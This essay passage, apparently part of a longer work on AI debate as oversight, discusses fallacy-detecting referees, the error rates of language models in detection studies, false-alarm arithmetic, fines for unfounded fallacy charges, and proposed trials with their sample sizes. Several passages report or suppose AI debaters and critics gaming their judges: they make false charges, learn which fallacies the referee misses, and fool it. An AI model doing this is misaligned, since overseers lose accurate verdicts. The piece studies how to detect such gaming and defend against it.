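The overseer has no side to defend, but irrelevant details can change how people judge a fallacy. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but different groups were told that they came from a person, an AI system or a mixture of the two. Comments with a fallacy averaged about 3.4 when the label named a person as the main author and about 2.6 when it named an AI system. The labels made no real difference to the ratings of sound comments. An overseer who knows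 that both debaters are machines may therefore be fairly strict, but might be more lenient if Alice attributed an argument to the hospital's engineers. Emotional language is another risk. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) used AI models to rewrite 200 arguments with emotional framing, and reports that this made the fallacies harder for people to detect.

A separate model may be a steadier referee. Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the labels hardly affected their ratings. But Claude was stricter than Gemini, giving sound comments an average of 2.85, below the middle of the scale, while Gemini gave them 3.59. Replacing one referee with another could therefore change which moves the debaters are allowed to make.

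Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it recognises correct answers better than the judge does, and the same probably applies to a referee. Even a competent referee may fail to convince the overseer. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a model to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it became accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. This is a reason to let a referee act on some violations instead of only giving advice, if it can recognise them reliably.

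Software treats both debaters alike and is immune to flattery, but it can enforce only what it can recognise.

### What a program can check

The table sorts the ten rules by the kind of check they need. Most need more than one.

| Rule | By form | By comparing texts | By judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Has each party had its turns? | | Is this remark a threat? |
| Obligation to defend | Has Alice replied to each challenge? | | Is her reply a defence or an evasion? |
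| Standpoint | | Is Bob attacking the claim that Alice made? | |
| Relevance | | | Does the reason bear on the standpoint? |
| Unexpressed premise | | Has Bob exaggerated what Alice implied? | Which premise did she leave out? |
| Starting point | Is the premise in the record? | Does a new sentence contradict an entry? | |
| Validity | Does the conclusion follow in formal logic? | Does the formal version match her words? | |
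| Argument scheme | Has she replied to the listed critical questions? | | Are her replies good enough? |
| Concluding | Has the loser withdrawn? | Does the winner claim more than the standpoint? | Has the defence succeeded? |
| Language use | | Has a word changed its meaning? | Is the wording clear enough? |

Ordinary software can check the form. For checks that compare texts, a language model can find the two relevant passages and show them side by side, so the overseer only has to read "some orders" next to "every order". The questions in the last column have no mechanical test, because a weak analogy has the same form as a strong one.

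Formal logic helps less than one might expect. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites an everyday argument as premises and a conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. An expert who checked 209 translations found 99 per cent correct. The system also adds premises that the arguer left out, and these made up about two fifths of all premises in the resulting dataset.

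Ryu and colleagues make an inconclusive argument valid by adding the premise that if its other premises are true, so is its conclusion. "The patch passed 10,000 tests, so it is safe" becomes valid once the system adds "If the patch passed 10,000 tests, it is safe." The argument then passes the solver's check, but somebody still has to judge the added premise. Rewriting the argument is useful mainly because it shows Bob which premise to challenge.

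### How accurately language models detect fallacies

A referee can miss a fallacy or flag a sound argument, and many tests measure only the misses. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool for questioning dubious texts on the web, tested a language model on 630 examples from LOGIC, a collection of fallacies. The model found nothing wrong with about 110 of them and identified the right fallacy in 84 per cent of the rest. It was best at recognising personal attacks and worst at appeals to popularity. LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so the test could not measure false alarms.

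*Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) added 502 sound sentences and tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1. The models missed almost no fallacies but flagged many sound sentences, and those that reasoned at length before answering tended to flag more. For example, Claude 3.7 flagged the advice that a beginner should start with a flat board as too general. On average, the models correctly named 87 per cent of false causes but only 8 per cent of quotations taken out of context. A referee with the original text would probably do better with quotations.

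Newer models have a subtler weakness that fallacy tests can miss. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) examined the sound arguments in four test collections and found most of them too easy. Two annotators found that only three of the 183 they checked used the same argument scheme as one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore score well by treating every appeal to an expert as fallacious.

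To test this, Singh and colleagues had a model write sound arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. For example, a sound argument about the climate might cite a climatologist, while the fallacious one cites a talk-show host. The table gives the percentage of sound arguments that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary sound comments | Sound arguments that share a fallacy's scheme |
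|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained to detect fallacies | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The researchers also had the model write arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. ModernBERT labelled 85.9 per cent of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme and 0.4 per cent with the original fallacy. It had learned to identify an argument's scheme, but not to judge whether the argument was good.

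These percentages depend heavily on the test. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for the type, both Claude models flagged the lookalikes less often than the ordinary comments. Three people confirmed that 67 of 72 sampled lookalikes were sound, so hidden fallacies explain little of the result. But the researchers warn that the rates do not predict how often a detector would be wrong in use. A developer would have to measure the detector's errors on real debates, with the prompt that the referee will use.

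The collection behind this table covers eight fallacies, such as slippery slopes and appeals to tradition, and most of them break the argument scheme rule. A good score on it would not show that a model can notice when Alice denies a starting point she accepted ten turns earlier.

Even experts often disagree about what counts as a fallacy. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, by Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), two experts spent about 380 hours, including five rounds of discussion, marking twenty types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian social media posts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.62 for where the fallacies were and 0.54 for which type they were. Agreement was 0.67 for personal attacks, 0.56 for straw men, 0.44 for irrelevant diversions and 0.34 for cherry picking. The best detector Ramponi and colleagues trained scored 33 out of 100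 for finding and naming the fallacies, though all their models were small by current standards.

Annotators agree more when the examples are clearer. Those who labelled the generated sentences in *Socrates or Smartypants* reached 0.77 on a different scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A referee that penalised every suspected diversion or case of cherry picking would often be deciding cases on which experts disagree.

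### Most alarms could be false

Suppose the debates in a trial contain 1,000 moves, 50 of which are fallacies. A detector catches 80 per cent of the fallacies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound moves. These rates are assumptions, but fairly generous ones given the results above. The detector then raises

50 × 0.8 = 40 correct alarms and 950 × 0.1 = 95 false alarms.

Only 40 of the detector's 135 alarms, or 30 per cent, are correct, because sound moves far outnumber fallacies. If each debate has 20 moves, the average debate contains one fallacy and about two false alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than 4.2 per cent of sound moves.

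A second detector could help. If both had these rates and made independent errors, both would flag 32 real fallacies and about 10 sound moves, so more than three quarters of their shared flags would be correct. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. Three of the four detectors that Singh and colleagues tested flagged more of the lookalikes than of the ordinary comments when they had to name a fallacy.

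A referee this unreliable can still ask useful questions, but it should not delete moves or deduct points. If it flags a possibly improper appeal to authority, it can ask Alice who the expert is and whether the subject is within that person's field. If her argument is sound, she can answer in a sentence. Software could therefore reject clear violations of form, and a language model could display conflicting passages side by side. Where a rule calls for judgement, the model would suggest a critical question, Bob would decide whether to press it, and the overseer would assess the answer.

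### Unfounded charges of fallacy

Bob can also abuse the rules by falsely accusing Alice of breaking them. He needs only five words to say "That is a straw man", while Alice may need fifty to show that it isn't. If she has a word limit, her reply leaves less room for her argument, even when the charge fails.

The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments already behaved this way without any fallacy rules. Against the weakened judge, the critic often falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Against the stronger judge, it sometimes complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real, and this occasionally won it a few of the judge's eight votes. A list of named fallacies would give such a critic more charges to choose from and make those charges sound more authoritative.

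The rules themselves offer some protection. A charge of fallacy is a standpoint, so Bob has to defend it by quoting the move, naming the rule and explaining how the move breaks it. If he succeeds, Alice loses that argument, but Bob has not shown that the patch is faulty.

A designer could also fine a debater for each charge that the referee rejects. Let *g* be what Bob gains if the referee upholds a charge, *c* the fine if it does not, and *q* the probability that the referee upholds an unfounded charge. Unfounded charges lose points on average only if

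*c* > *g* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10 per cent, a fine of about a ninth of the gain is enough to deter false charges. But Bob can challenge the sound moves that the referee is most likely to misjudge. If the referee misjudges those moves 58.9 per cent of the time, as ModernBERT did with the lookalikes, the fine must exceed 1.43 × *g*. If the referee upheld 80 per cent of fair charges, Bob would still profit from making them as long as the fine was below 4 × *g*. If it upheld only half, the fine would have to stay below *g*, so any fine that deterred the false charges would deter the fair ones too.

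### Good form and right answers

Rewarding debaters for keeping to the rules, like rewarding them for seeming reasonable, could make them agreeable instead of correct.

A referee that mistakes schemes for fallacies would also teach debaters to avoid sound arguments. If it often flagged appeals to experts, Alice would learn not to cite the pharmacist who wrote the order specification, even when the pharmacist is the best authority available.

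A format meant to help the judge can make the answers worse. In a version of their experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues made the solver write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length, which should be easier to check. Its accuracy peaked below that of the ordinary solver and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format took some of the model's capacity away from the mathematics. A numbered proof is not a critical discussion, but the result is a reason to be cautious about rewarding form.

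It therefore seems safest to base the reward on the verdict about the standpoint and give no points for good manners. The exceptions would be penalties for rejected charges and excessive length, which deter specific ways of exploiting the judge.

### A proposed trial with four arms

In a proposed test of the stages and the enforced rules, researchers would randomly assign each judge to one of four groups, or arms.

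| Arm | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question and two possible answers |
| Plain debate | The same, with alternating speeches by two AI debaters |
| Stages only | A debate with an agreed standpoint, a record of starting points, arguments and a closing statement of what remains in dispute |
| Stages and enforced rules | The same stages, with software and a referee enforcing the rules as described above |

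Comparing plain debate with the direct answer shows whether debate helps. Comparing the staged arm without enforcement to plain debate shows what the stages add by themselves, and comparing the two staged arms shows what enforcement adds.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is a good model for the rest of the design. Each of its judges read only one debate, so one transcript could not influence their judgment of another. The researchers also produced two versions of every debate, with the speeches in opposite orders, so that neither side could benefit from the speaking order.

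All three debates should have the same length, for example 600 words (six speeches of 100 words). The limit must include the record of starting points and the referee's messages. Otherwise judges in the last arm would read more than judges in the other arms, and any improvement might come from the extra information. Debaters in the staged arms would have less room for their arguments, but an overseer with limited time would face the same trade-off.

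Every judge would choose an answer and state a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading anything, then do both again at the end. Judges in the direct-answer arm would wait between answers for about as long as it takes to read a debate. This would show how much answers change without a debate, and so how much of a gain like that of Carro and colleagues' debate group could be regression to the mean. Each arm should also have similar numbers of judges who start with the right and the wrong belief about the topic.

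The researchers plant a fallacy on the true side for a third of the questions, plant one on the false side for another third, and leave the rest unaltered. They insert the fallacy before the opponent's next speech so that, unlike in the detective debates, the opponent can object to it. For each question, the planted fallacy should be as similar as possible across the three debate arms.

People should check each planted fallacy against a written criterion. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) accepts an example of equivocation only if the example uses a word with several meanings to link unrelated ideas. Several checkers are better than one, because even people looking for fallacies miss some. Singh and colleagues hid eight fallacies among the arguments they gave to three annotators, who caught seven, seven and six. The debates should also include sound arguments that resemble fallacies, such as an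 appeal to a real expert, so that researchers can count the referee's false alarms.

The main outcome is the percentage of judges who choose the right answer at the end. The researchers would also use the Brier score to compare the judges' confidence with their accuracy, because enforcement that made judges more confident without making them more accurate would be dangerous. The researchers could also test whether judges who begin with little confidence benefit most. In Carro and colleagues' study, these judges improved by about four points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

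### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose 57.6 per cent of judges are right after a plain debate, as in Carro and colleagues' study, and a better procedure would raise this to 67.6 per cent. The trial should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With one judgement per judge, the number of judges per arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

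= 7.84 × (0.576 × 0.424 + 0.676 × 0.324) / 0.1² ≈ 364.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and the 80 per cent chance. The four arms together need 1,456 judges, nearly three times as many as Carro and colleagues had in five experiments. They calculated a minimum of only 200 for their whole study because they planned for a larger effect.

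Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would require about 1,500 judges per arm. If the researchers correct for making three comparisons by dividing the 5 per cent significance level by three, they need about 485 judges per arm to detect the ten-point rise. They may need still more because several judges will read the same transcript, so an unusually clear or confusing debate will affect all of them.

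Planting fallacies on both sides can also make average accuracy hide the effect of enforcement. In the detective debates, a fallacy seemed to move verdicts about seven points towards the side that used it, though that estimate was very uncertain. If enforcement cancelled this effect completely, accuracy would rise by seven points where the false side had the fallacy and fall by seven where the true side had it, leaving the average unchanged.

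The researchers should therefore also report results for the three types of debate separately. With 364 judges per arm, each type would have about 121, enough to detect a difference of roughly 17 points. Detecting a ten-point difference within each type would take 1,092 judges per arm. Enforcement could still raise the overall average if, in the debates without planted fallacies, false answers depended more on fallacies than true answers did, or if enforcement led judges to examine the evidence more closely.

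### A second trial with trained debaters

Even a good result would apply only to debaters that follow instructions and have not been trained against the referee. Training can override instructions, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' critics. The same test would apply to Musi and colleagues' proposal for models that argue by the rules of critical discussion.

Debaters trained under the rules might learn to argue better. They might also learn which fallacies the referee misses, which legitimate moves it wrongly flags, or which harmless-looking starting points decide the dispute. A trial without training cannot show which of these will happen.

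A second proposed trial would train separate pairs of debaters under three conditions: plain debate, stages only, and enforced rules. An AI judge would give the rewards, since training needs far more verdicts than people could provide. Both debaters in a pair should learn at the same time. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver against a critic that did not learn, the result was no better than training without a critic.

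The researchers would use questions with known answers but would not use those answers to set the rewards. They would track the accuracy of the debaters' answers and the judge's verdicts throughout training. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through, so the trial should continue well past any such plateau to see whether the gains last. People and a different AI model, neither involved in training, would count fallacies and unfounded charges in samples of the debates. If the training referee reported fewer fallacies over time while the outside checkers found as many as before, the debaters would have learned to fool the referee.

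Finally, new human judges, divided into the same arms as in the first trial, would read debates by the trained models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters made an AI judge four percentage points more accurate. If training under the rules improved human judges' accuracy by a similarly small amount, a trial with 364 judges per arm would probably not detect the improvement.
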